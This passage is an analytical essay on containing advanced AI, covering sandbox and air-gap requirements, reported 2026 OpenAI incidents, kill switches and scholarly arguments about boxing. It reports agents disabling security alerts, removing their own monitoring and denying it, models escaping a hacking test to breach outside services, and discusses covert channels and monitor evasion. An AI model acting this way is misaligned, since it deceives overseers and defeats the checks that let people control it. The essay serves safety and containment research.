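1. **No unintended channels.** The AI must not reach the internet, signal by radio or leave itself notes for the next test.
2. **Honest logs and debugging data.** A programmer who pauses the AI and inspects it must see the computation itself, not something the AI has chosen to display.
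3. **Reliable checks.** The container should include tripwires, which stop the AI when something looks wrong. The AI must not be able to remove them or study them in detail.
4. **Reproducible runs.** The same inputs must give the same behaviour, with all randomness coming from a starting number that the researchers chose.
5. **Secure reset.** Researchers must be able to return the hardware to a clean state, so the AI must never be able to rewrite firmware.
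6. **Separate tests.** Experiments on the same hardware must not be able to communicate.

They add that a container has to stay secure even if the AI turns out to be much more intelligent than its testers expected.

Babcock and colleagues don't think an air gap is enough to protect a test, because it helps with only part of the first requirement and with none of the other five. Machines with no network connection could still produce false logs and pass hidden messages from one experiment to the next.

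Computations are hard to reproduce exactly on modern hardware, even without an adversary. Computers round fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add their results in a different order each time, and a difference in the last digit can eventually change a word in the model's answer. Researchers can force a fixed order, but this slows the computation.

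An episode at OpenAI illustrates the third requirement. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, two of the company's agents weakened its monitoring in early October 2026 while working on internal programming tasks. One turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI found that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but had taken ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. An air gap would not have prevented this, because the agents could reach the tripwires.

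Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may ignore or disable a tripwire that seems to give false alarms. This is a reason to prefer tripwires that detect plain technical facts, such as code running where it should not, over those meant to infer whether the AI is planning something.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best public evidence of how software containment holds up against strong models. The models that escaped from a hacking test in July broke into four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* adds that they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. The article reports a talk in which security entrepreneur Erik Vaughan stressed that nobody had unplugged a cable. The isolation was a setting that turned off the internet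 on a shared cloud computer.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It required stronger sandboxes for any task that runs code written by a model, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also widened its monitoring with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the work if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes.

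OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company also reports great cost and delays to its research. A sandbox that can hold a strong model is therefore considerably more expensive than the "light" containment that Babcock and colleagues had in mind.

The second failure came on 20 September, when a research model got limited internet access through a gap in the new restrictions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did raise an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To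 Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The run continued for about another two and a half hours.

The model did little with its access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that it sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France. OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, said the main question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch over it and restart as soon as possible.

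The monitoring has a somewhat better record than the barriers. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors switched on, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape. The models breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours later, so staff would have had plenty of time to intervene. But a replay is an easier test than a new incident, because the engineers already knew what the monitors had to catch. An alert after 30 minutes would also come too late to stop a model from sending out a password.

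After the second pause, OpenAI combined restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity checks, traffic filters, a divided network and automatic stops. It strengthened these defences using flaws its own attacking agents had found, such as ways out of virtual machines, and it now requires intensive testing of this kind in its safety cases. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, also found ways for agents to avoid it. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that neither group had verified the fixes.

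The models have no live internet access, but the new system is not air-gapped. Diario TI reports that OpenAI acknowledges the system is not completely separate from outside networks, because running and monitoring the experiments requires some connections. According to Clubic, researchers still control their experiments remotely. This requires a network link to the data centre, and software controls what passes over it.

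Sandboxes are still useful despite these failures. Cloud companies run competing customers' programs on the same machines every day, and virtual machines nearly always keep them apart. But these companies' attackers have mostly been human, with limited time and patience. OpenAI's models looked for flaws in a large, changing system from the inside, while the company was watching for exactly that. OpenAI's sandboxes failed twice within about ten weeks, the second time after a major effort to strengthen them.

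### A comparison

The table sets a good software sandbox against a well-run air gap with physical barriers.

| | Software sandbox | Physical isolation |
|---|---|---|
| What must be correct | Kernel, hypervisor, firmware, settings and every permitted service | Walls, shielding, a complete absence of cables and radios, and control of the door |
| Typical failure | An unknown software flaw or a wrong setting | A connection somebody added, a smuggled drive or a persuaded employee |
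| How people notice a failure | Automated monitoring, within minutes if it watches the right place | Searches, inspections and door records; a stray signal may leave no trace |
| Main costs | Engineering time and extra computing for monitoring | Buildings, guards, staff on site and a private copy of every support service |
| Speed of work | Fast, with remote access and frequent changes | Slow, because people and files have to pass through the door |
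| Fit with large clusters | Extends to any number of machines, but each needs the right settings | Easy for a few servers, hard for a cluster that thousands of people use |

The two approaches work well together because they fail in different ways. Skill at hacking helps an AI against almost everything in the first column but very little in the second, where the weak points are mostly people. An AI that breaks out of its virtual machine in an air-gapped building controls a computer that cannot contact anyone. The building also needs sandboxes inside it, since its walls help with only one of the six requirements.

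### The cost of unplugging a data centre

After the July break-in, many people asked why OpenAI did not simply disconnect its models. The anonymous OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom complained that nearly every one of his posts drew five to ten comments asking this. He thought the comments showed how little the public understood about the conditions in which laboratories train and test models. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET, reports that he called sandboxing harder than it sounds but tractable.

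Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who said that air-gapping would mean moving research teams into data centres, objects to it because of staffing and overhead. AI companies put data centres where land and electricity are cheap, and few of their researchers live nearby. A company with several sites would need a team at each one, or would have to fly people around. The overhead includes replacing everything the researchers normally get over the network. *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models* (Galpin-Swan, 2026) says that, besides the chips and the model, a disconnected site needs its own systems for monitoring, reporting, identity, policy and audit. Galpin-Swan works for DXC Technology, which sells help with such projects and so has some interest in making them sound difficult. But the list matches OpenAI's experience, because OpenAI kept outside connections for several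 of these functions.

Others think physical isolation is worth the expense. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads global cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, argues for true air gaps with no network path out, according to Live in the Future's newsletter *AI Weekly* (2026), which describes this as expensive but not impossible. Vaughan argues more generally that limiting what a model can reach is an engineering problem with known solutions, while working out whether people can trust it is a research problem with no deadline. He proposes disconnecting power grids, waterworks, payment systems and other critical services, and keeping AI out of those isolated networks altogether. That would protect the targets where an attack would be most dangerous without asking AI companies to relocate staff, but it would not protect companies like Hugging Face.

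OpenAI's Noam Brown replied to calls for air gaps that even isolated computers can leak. Tecnoandroid's *OpenAI: due PC isolati comunicano con il calore della CPU* reports that he cited experiments in which two neighbouring machines communicated through their temperature sensors. He is right, but such leaks are too slow to be a strong argument against air gaps. At the fastest rate in those experiments, 8 bits an hour, heat would carry 20 bits in two and a half hours, enough for two or three characters of plain text. In the same time, the model that escaped in September sent at least 20 questions to a chatbot and received answers. The same article mentions critics of OpenAI who add that the July incident is weak evidence for or against air gaps, because the isolation was never total.

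A rough calculation helps to weigh Adler's second objection. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If an air gap slowed research by 10%, the company would lose that much time in 250 days, and at 50% it would do so in only 50 days. Both pauses were partial, so the real loss was smaller than 25 days, and nobody has measured how much an air gap would slow a frontier laboratory. Still, a modest slowdown could be worth accepting if sandbox failures keep interrupting the work, but a severe one probably would not be, unless the harm to outsiders also counts.

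Competition makes a company less willing to accept even a modest slowdown. Adler doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that acted alone, and Babcock and colleagues predicted in 2017 that heavy containment would be ruled out in a race, because anyone who used it would fall behind. A rule that applied to every laboratory would remove the competitive part of the objection. Companies seem willing to accept some shared restrictions without a rule, since Anthropic began limiting its models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. But live web pages are much easier to cut off than the researchers.

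### Models on classified networks

Governments already run language models on networks that are not connected to the internet. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, told Bloomberg that the work had taken 18 months and that about 10,000 people could in theory get access. The model could read files that analysts gave it but did not learn from them. According to Google's documentation, the air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud can run Gemini models and is designed to stay disconnected permanently.

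A finished model can therefore do useful work behind an air gap, such as summarising reports, answering questions and writing code. Its users do not have to sit beside the computer, because the classified network has its own terminals. The model cannot look anything up online, and its knowledge becomes increasingly out of date until somebody brings in a new version by an approved route.

These systems provide less evidence about containment than they seem to. Their owners want to keep secrets from foreign spies, and an AI with thousands of readers in government could still influence them. The systems also use a fixed model, which is far easier to isolate than research environments such as OpenAI's, which change constantly. RAND says that builders could start on its design for isolated data centres now with proven technology, but that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical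 access make such centres unsuitable for general use.

An air gap would be more practical for the most dangerous tests than for all of a company's research. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, but a model with a terabyte of weights fits in the memory of one or two large AI servers. A company could carry a copy of the model into an isolated room, run its hacking tests there with a small team, and leave the rest of its research connected. The July escape happened during a hacking test with the usual guardrails off. An isolated test room would not have prevented the September escape, which happened during training.

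### Guillotine

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) combine both approaches in their proposed design, *Guillotine*. It is a hypervisor for AI models that could threaten humanity by accident or malice, and it has physical fail-safes in case the hypervisor fails.

Engineers usually design a hypervisor on the assumption that the programs above it know little about how it works. Mickens and colleagues assume that the AI will study the hypervisor and the hardware, perhaps for a long time, and use what it learns to take control later. They therefore want engineers to design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage it runs on. Much of the problem comes from sharing hardware. When a hypervisor and an AI take turns on the same processor, each leaves traces in it, and the AI can learn about the hypervisor by timing its own operations. Hardware that gives the hypervisor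 its own processor and memory removes many of these traces. Such a machine would be expensive to develop, and an AI company could not build it from the chips it already owns.

*Guillotine* takes its fail-safes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where designers assume that some layer of protection will eventually fail. One example is an electromechanical device that disconnects the network cables, which people can reverse. Another is flooding the data centre, which destroys the machines. Both are designed to work even if the hypervisor has failed.

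Guillotine is a proposal, and Mickens and colleagues do not claim to have built a data centre around it. Its hypervisor would still be software running on complicated chips, so it could contain mistakes. But the design allows for this by giving people a way to act after a mistake without having to find it first.

### Stopping a run

OpenAI has since built Control Room, which stops a model more quickly but works entirely through software. It announced the system in November, after the run in September failed to stop automatically. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job receives an identification number, and any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room that the job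 still has permission. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system withdraws its permission through Control Room, and the engine refuses all further requests from that job.

OpenAI put the check in the engine because the research jobs are written by many people and change too often to hold a critical safeguard. Shutting down a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request until it returns, so an attack that disables the service also stops the models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this rule covered frontier research first and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days. The company also checks constantly for models running outside the system.

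The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines handle too many requests to check permission for each one, so they reuse a recent permission for a short time. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this shortcut. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

A model that produces 100 tokens a second can write 3,500 tokens, or roughly 2,600 words, in 35 seconds. In two and a half hours it can write 900,000 tokens. Control Room would therefore have helped a lot in September. Reducing the last 35 seconds to zero would help much less because, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, they start only when somebody gives the order. If monitors take 15 minutes to raise an alert, a person takes three to respond and the team uses its full 30 minutes to decide, the model has 48 minutes before the order is given. Letting the monitor give the order itself, which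 Control Room allows, would save far more time than a faster stop but cause more false alarms.

CIOL also notes that the job's own programs may keep running after the model stops producing output. If the model had already written and started a program that copies files, Control Room would not necessarily end it.

Cutting the power stops the AI, at least on that machine. A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second and does not depend on the inference engine, the kernel or the hypervisor. But data centres have backup batteries and generators, so the switch has to be between these and the machines. Many data centres already have an emergency button that disconnects everything, including the backup supply. Disconnecting the network cables is gentler, because the programs can no longer reach anything outside but keep running, so investigators can still examine them.

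The physical methods are more certain, but also much harder to use. A power cut stops every job in the building, destroys any work since the last saved copy, and erases the evidence in the computers' memory. People will hesitate to do that because of a doubtful alert. In the simplest model, it makes sense to stop if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the alert is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. If the harm would be $10 million and halting one job costs $1,000, staff should halt it whenever the chance is above 0.01%. If cutting the power costs $1 million, the same harm justifies it only above 10%. Staff can therefore use a cheap halt early and often, while an expensive one suits a situation in which the cheap one has visibly failed.

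A laboratory can use both physical isolation and a software sandbox, and can copy Control Room's best feature in hardware. A relay on the network cable can be built to need a constant current to stay closed. If the current stops, whether because a guard presses a button, the monitoring system crashes or somebody cuts the wire, a spring opens the relay and the cluster goes offline. The relay costs very little, but the laboratory loses hours of research each time it opens by mistake, and a team that loses enough of them will be tempted to wedge it shut.

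## Arguments over whether a sealed room is enough

Critics think a sealed room is not enough, even with every available barrier installed and in good repair. Some doubt that any room can hold a mind far more able than its builders. Others accept that a room might, but think it would be useless or that keeping a mind in it would be wrong.

### A prisoner with years to think

The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could examine and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) responds by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to captors who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argues that the prisoner could surely, over some years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

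If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its captors, a year for the prisoner takes 32 seconds for them. In two weeks of their time, it has 38,000 years to plan.

The argument that a sealed room is not enough has two premises: an AI could think far faster than people, and a prisoner with enough time to think will find a way out. The second premise is weaker, because more time helps only if a way out exists. A person confined to a house has hands and can try the windows or the lock on the door. An AI in a well-built room has no hands, and it cannot make an opening in a concrete wall by thinking.

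Thinking faster doesn't widen the routes that do exist, either. If heat can carry 8 bits an hour out of the room, that limit holds however fast the AI thinks. An operator who takes a minute to type a reply keeps the AI waiting for almost two years of its own time, and in an eight-hour shift the AI gets at most 480 such replies. It can plan each message with great care, but it gets no extra chances to see how people react. The captors also control how long the AI runs, because they supply the electricity. If they allow one second of computing per question, even Vinge's prisoner has only about twelve days of its own time to think about each answer.

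The remaining escape routes are the answers, the people who read them, and any flaws the room's builders overlooked. Vinge's original wording points to the answers. In *Technological Singularity*, a slightly changed version of the essay, the prisoner only finds "a way to escape". The original is more precise because advice is the one thing the captors want to take out of the house.

Flaws that the room's designers overlooked are harder to judge. Vinge calls a mind that is only faster than a human's "weakly superhuman" and expects a strongly superhuman one to differ in kind, much as a dog might gain no human insight from a thousand years of extra thought. A strongly superhuman AI might notice a physical effect unknown to human engineers. Nobody can rule that out or say how likely it is, and it would threaten any safeguard that depends on human knowledge of physics. Vinge's comparison is therefore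 a good reason to distrust the AI's answers, but a much weaker reason to expect the room's containment to fail.

### Limits that intelligence may not overcome

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarizes a report that Vermeer and Heitzenrater wrote for RAND. They propose that some safeguards could be reliable even against a superintelligent attacker, because the limits of computation, information theory and physics would still apply to it. They call this a hypothesis and do not promise a perfect defence. Most of the safeguards they discuss are ones people already use against each other.

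In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's main example, Alice sends Bob a secret message, and an AI named AIvan tries to read it. AIvan becomes more capable at each stage, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, and Alice and Bob add a defence each time. They take their keys offline, shield their equipment with a Faraday cage, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message.

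The one-time pad is an example of a limit that intelligence cannot overcome. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the digit 7, and they already share a secret random digit, 5. She adds them to get 12 and sends only the last digit, 2. Bob subtracts 5 from 12 and recovers the 7. AIvan sees the 2, but for every digit from 0 to 9 that Alice might have sent, exactly one key would produce a 2. Since all ten keys are equally likely, AIvan can learn nothing about Alice's digit from the 2, even with unlimited time to think.

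The same arithmetic can protect a secret from the people who guard it. If one digit of a release code is 7, one keyholder can have a random digit, say 3, and another can have the 4 that completes it. An AI that wins over one keyholder still learns nothing about the 7. Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend splitting secrets like this and requiring several people to approve an action. They add that persuasion is uncertain, and that each attempt gives people a chance to notice what the AI is doing.

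Critics of the RAND report answer that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and neither shielding nor encryption helps if an attacker tricks someone with access. Limits on bandwidth may not help either, since a harmful message can be short. The critics also doubt that defenders would have time to test and replace their safeguards if AI went from human-level to far superhuman ability within months.

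These objections mostly concern how people use the safeguards. Nobody has broken a one-time pad whose owners followed the rules, but in the 1940s Soviet agencies reused some of their pads, so American codebreakers could read parts of the messages. An air gap has a similar weakness if staff carry drives across it. The hypothesis therefore depends on whether people can follow strict procedures for years against an attacker that may need only one lapse. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that failures will happen, but argue that good safeguards would expose an attack and delay it long enough for people to respond. They say researchers still have to test this.

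The dispute is also about where to put the barriers. Strengthening targets such as power grids and weapons systems would help even against an AI that had been stolen or that its makers had released to the public, but it would require work at every site worth attacking. A sealed room puts the effort in one place but protects people only from the AI inside it.

It makes sense to do that early because, as Vermeer concludes in a separate paper, existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable way to counter a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare containment measures they can apply quickly and do more research on containment.

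### A theorem about predicting harm

The computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this correctly for every program.

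Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when it would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that says whether running program R on input D will harm humans. They then show that no such function can exist:

1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and always gives the right answer.
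2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also reveals whether T stops.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

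For example, suppose T checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To classify the resulting HaltHarm correctly, the checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true. A programmer could write a similar program for countless other mathematical questions, and no single method can answer them all.

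The proof is sound, but it is about a checker that must classify every possible program. People may still be able to judge a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a "busy beaver", the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. No general method can decide whether a machine is a busy beaver. When they published in 2021, nobody knew the answer even for machines with five internal states, partly because nobody had proved that about 40 machines that seemed to run forever actually did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases.

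A sealed room can also restrict a program without anyone having to predict what the program will do. The third step of the proof depends on this kind of isolation. Running T is harmless because a Turing machine is, in the paper's words, "isolated from the external world". The theorem thus assumes that a perfectly isolated program can't hurt anyone. A room that blocked every output would be safe whatever program ran inside, and would fail the paper's definition of containment only because it would block harmless programs too.

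A time limit also makes prediction easier. If the room's power shuts off after an hour, the checker only has to determine whether T stops within that hour, which it can do by running T in isolation for the same length of time.

Alternatively, a checker can refuse whatever it cannot verify. The Linux kernel does this with small programs that users load into it. Its verifier rejects any program that it cannot show will finish and use only permitted memory. Some of the rejected programs are harmless, and programmers have to rewrite them until they pass. The theorem doesn't rule out this kind of checker, because the checker may reject harmless programs. However, researchers have found bugs in the verifier that let dangerous programs through.

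Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, whereas people would want a superintelligent AI to take in the state of the whole world and help with problems like epidemics and poverty. This is a serious objection to relying on verification. Nobody knows how to define "harms humans" precisely enough for a computer to check it, so a strict checker would probably refuse nearly every answer worth having. But a safe system being of little use is a different problem from the one in the theorem. The paper's practical conclusion is also much milder than its title. It is that people will, at best, have to accept an error rate that they can make very small but never zero, which is also true of any lock.

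### A room that lets nothing out

Burying a computer under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near it would keep the world safe from the AI inside. It would also make the AI useless, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence. The argument goes roughly as follows:

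1. People build very capable AI because they want it to change the world, for example by curing cancer.
2. It can do this only through answers that people act on.
3. If an answer goes far beyond human knowledge, nobody can check that it does only what the AI says it does.
4. So an AI that is allowed to be this useful can also do harm.

Suppose the AI may talk only to Alice, who builds the machines it designs. She has to carry out many steps she doesn't understand, because otherwise she wouldn't have needed the AI. The AI can then act outside the room through her, without her breaking any rule. Yudkowsky's AI-box games, by contrast, were about whether an AI could talk a guard into releasing it.

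The third premise is true of a new drug but not of a formal mathematical proof, which people can check without trusting the AI that found it. The page is right that no barrier lets through only good influence, but wrong that people lose the safety of containment once they let the AI affect the world at all. A short list of checked proofs gives the AI much less influence than a factory that builds whatever the AI designs.

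The objection also has less force when the room is used for testing. Researchers who want to know whether an AI is dangerous need only a short verdict, which they can write themselves, and not a cure for a disease. The AI can still try to influence that verdict by behaving well during the test, but nobody has to build a machine they don't understand.

*If Anyone Builds It* adds that developers will not keep their AIs in boxes, because a connected AI earns more money. It argues that if one company did box its AI, control of the future would pass to a more reckless company. Vinge made a related point about rules built into an AI's mind. He expected such rules to make an AI clearly less able than unrestricted versions, so competition would favour the more dangerous ones.

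OpenAI and Anthropic have since restricted live internet access during parts of development, but both still sell agents that use the internet. The prediction has therefore held for finished products but not for some training and testing. Sealing one AI in a room cannot address the point about competition, because it does not contain AIs elsewhere.

### A thousand questions

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, suggests using the most capable AI rarely, as a compromise between confinement that makes it useless and confinement that is unsafe. A self-driving car makes decisions every second, so to have less than one fatal error in a million hours of driving, it can make no more than about one fatal decision in 3.6 billion. A confined AI that only answers questions might need to answer only a thousand in total, if people save it for problems that nothing else can solve.

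Turchin's example has a thousand uses, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives a 90% chance of no catastrophe at all. Uses add up in the same way as exits from a room, so the total risk depends heavily on their number:

| Uses | Chance of at least one catastrophe, at 1 in 10,000 per use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

Turchin uses the example to show that people do not need "infinitely strong safety". He is right, but a 9.5% risk would be far too high if the catastrophe could kill everyone. Reducing the total risk of a thousand uses to 0.1% would require a risk of about one in a million per use. Nobody knows how to measure a risk that small for an AI more capable than any tested so far.

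People can also use the AI less often by asking it for tools. Instead of asking about one drug after another, they could ask once for a narrow program that searches for drugs, then run it as often as they like. But the program would be much longer and harder to check than an answer about one drug, and any hidden fault in it would take effect outside the room every time somebody ran it. A limit on uses therefore works only alongside a limit on what each answer may contain.

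The box itself has four levels, which Turchin models on a nuclear power station:

- **Safe design.** A reactor's fuel and structure make a nuclear explosion practically impossible. Similarly, developers would build the AI so that it could not easily improve itself.
- **Early detection.** Detectors in a reactor notice a rise in neutrons and trigger emergency rods. In the box, tripwires would stop the AI at the first sign that it had turned against its owners.
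- **Isolation.** The reactor has a concrete building around it, and the AI has a sealed room.
- **Measures outside.** The reactor has an exclusion zone. For an escaped AI, Turchin lists speculative ideas such as a piece of data that would make it shut down on reading it.

Turchin puts most trust in early detection. An AI cannot start hiding its thoughts until it has decided to hide them, so a monitor that reads its reasoning might catch that decision before it is hidden, though the window could be as short as a millisecond. The room can help by limiting the AI's resources. An AI that secretly built a model of itself to improve would more than double its use of computing power, which people could notice.

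Turchin estimates that if a system has 30 measures that each have a 90% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Turchin also gives the main reason to doubt this figure: an AI capable enough to defeat one measure may be able to defeat them all. If there is a 20% chance that the AI can defeat them all, the chance of total failure is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.04), or about 23%, and adding more weak measures could never bring it below 20%.

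For this reason, Turchin recommends the box for AIs of roughly human ability, and thinks that nobody could safely run a vastly superhuman one even once, whatever question they asked it. He thinks that if people ever need the physical isolation, they have probably already failed, though it might still have about a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. That figure is a guess, but it makes sense to treat walls as a late line of defence, because by the time an AI is testing them, the efforts to give it safe goals and to monitor it have both failed. The Chernobyl disaster is a further warning, because it happened during a safety test and the emergency rods briefly made the reaction stronger.

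Limited use would suit a government project with a few very hard problems to solve, but not a company that makes its money by answering questions for hundreds of millions of people. Turchin accepts that boxing is a local solution, because other developers may refuse to use it.

### If the prisoner can suffer

All these arguments treat the AI only as a danger to others. But if it has experiences that can go well or badly for it, locking it up may harm it, and people need a good reason to harm anyone. Armstrong's comparison of containment with solitary confinement adds to this concern, since long isolation seriously harms human prisoners.

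In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims point out that many safety measures, including constraint, surveillance, deception and alteration, would raise ethical questions if used on humans. A containment room can involve all four, since it restricts the AI, records what it does, may show it an imitation world, and may reset its memory afterwards. Long, Sebo and Sims conclude that protecting people from AI is in moderately strong tension with treating AI well, and they call for measures that serve both aims where possible. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad are more pessimistic in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024). They argue that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them.

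Speed could make the harm much larger. If Vinge's prisoner experiences time in proportion to how fast it thinks, a week in the room would feel like 19,000 years. A 1% chance that the AI was suffering would then mean an expected 190 years of suffering. Nobody knows whether a machine would experience anything, or whether its experience of time would scale with its speed.

Sceptics doubt that a contained AI would suffer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case a computer program would be unlikely to have it, however intelligent it became. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI is close to being conscious or to acting on its own motivations, and treats it as a powerful tool that people can misuse. The two people who wrote it say that they have no special knowledge of AI, so their doubts carry less weight than Seth's. Scientists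 do not agree on what makes anything conscious, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, so it would be rash to assume either that a contained AI suffers or that it can't.

Even a conscious AI might not mind the room. Isolation hurts people because they evolved to need company, movement and daylight. An AI like BoMAI, which cares only about the reward for its current task, can get everything it wants without leaving. An AI trained on human writing might have picked up a humanlike dislike of confinement, or might only have learned to write as if it had. Its complaints are therefore weak evidence that it minds, and a manipulative AI would make the same complaints to an operator. It would be safer for people outside the room to decide in advance how to treat the AI, so that the operator does not have to judge its pleas alone.

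Quarantine is probably a better comparison than prison. Governments sometimes confine innocent people who may carry a dangerous disease. Most people accept this if the danger is real, the confinement is no longer than necessary, and the conditions are decent. The same standard would allow a laboratory to seal up an AI for testing. It would count against running thousands of copies when ten would be enough, or keeping an AI confined for years because nobody had reviewed its case. Storing the AI's weights instead of deleting them would let the laboratory correct a mistake, but it would have to protect the stored copy from theft.

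A sealed room may also hide harm from the people who could stop it. Bostrom uses "mind crime" to mean wrongs done inside a computer, such as an AI simulating conscious people to study them and then erasing them. Sealing the room might encourage this, because an AI that cannot observe real people has more reason to simulate them. Walls and Faraday cages would not protect the simulated people, who would be inside with the AI. Researchers would have to examine the computation itself to find them, and nobody yet knows what signs to look for.
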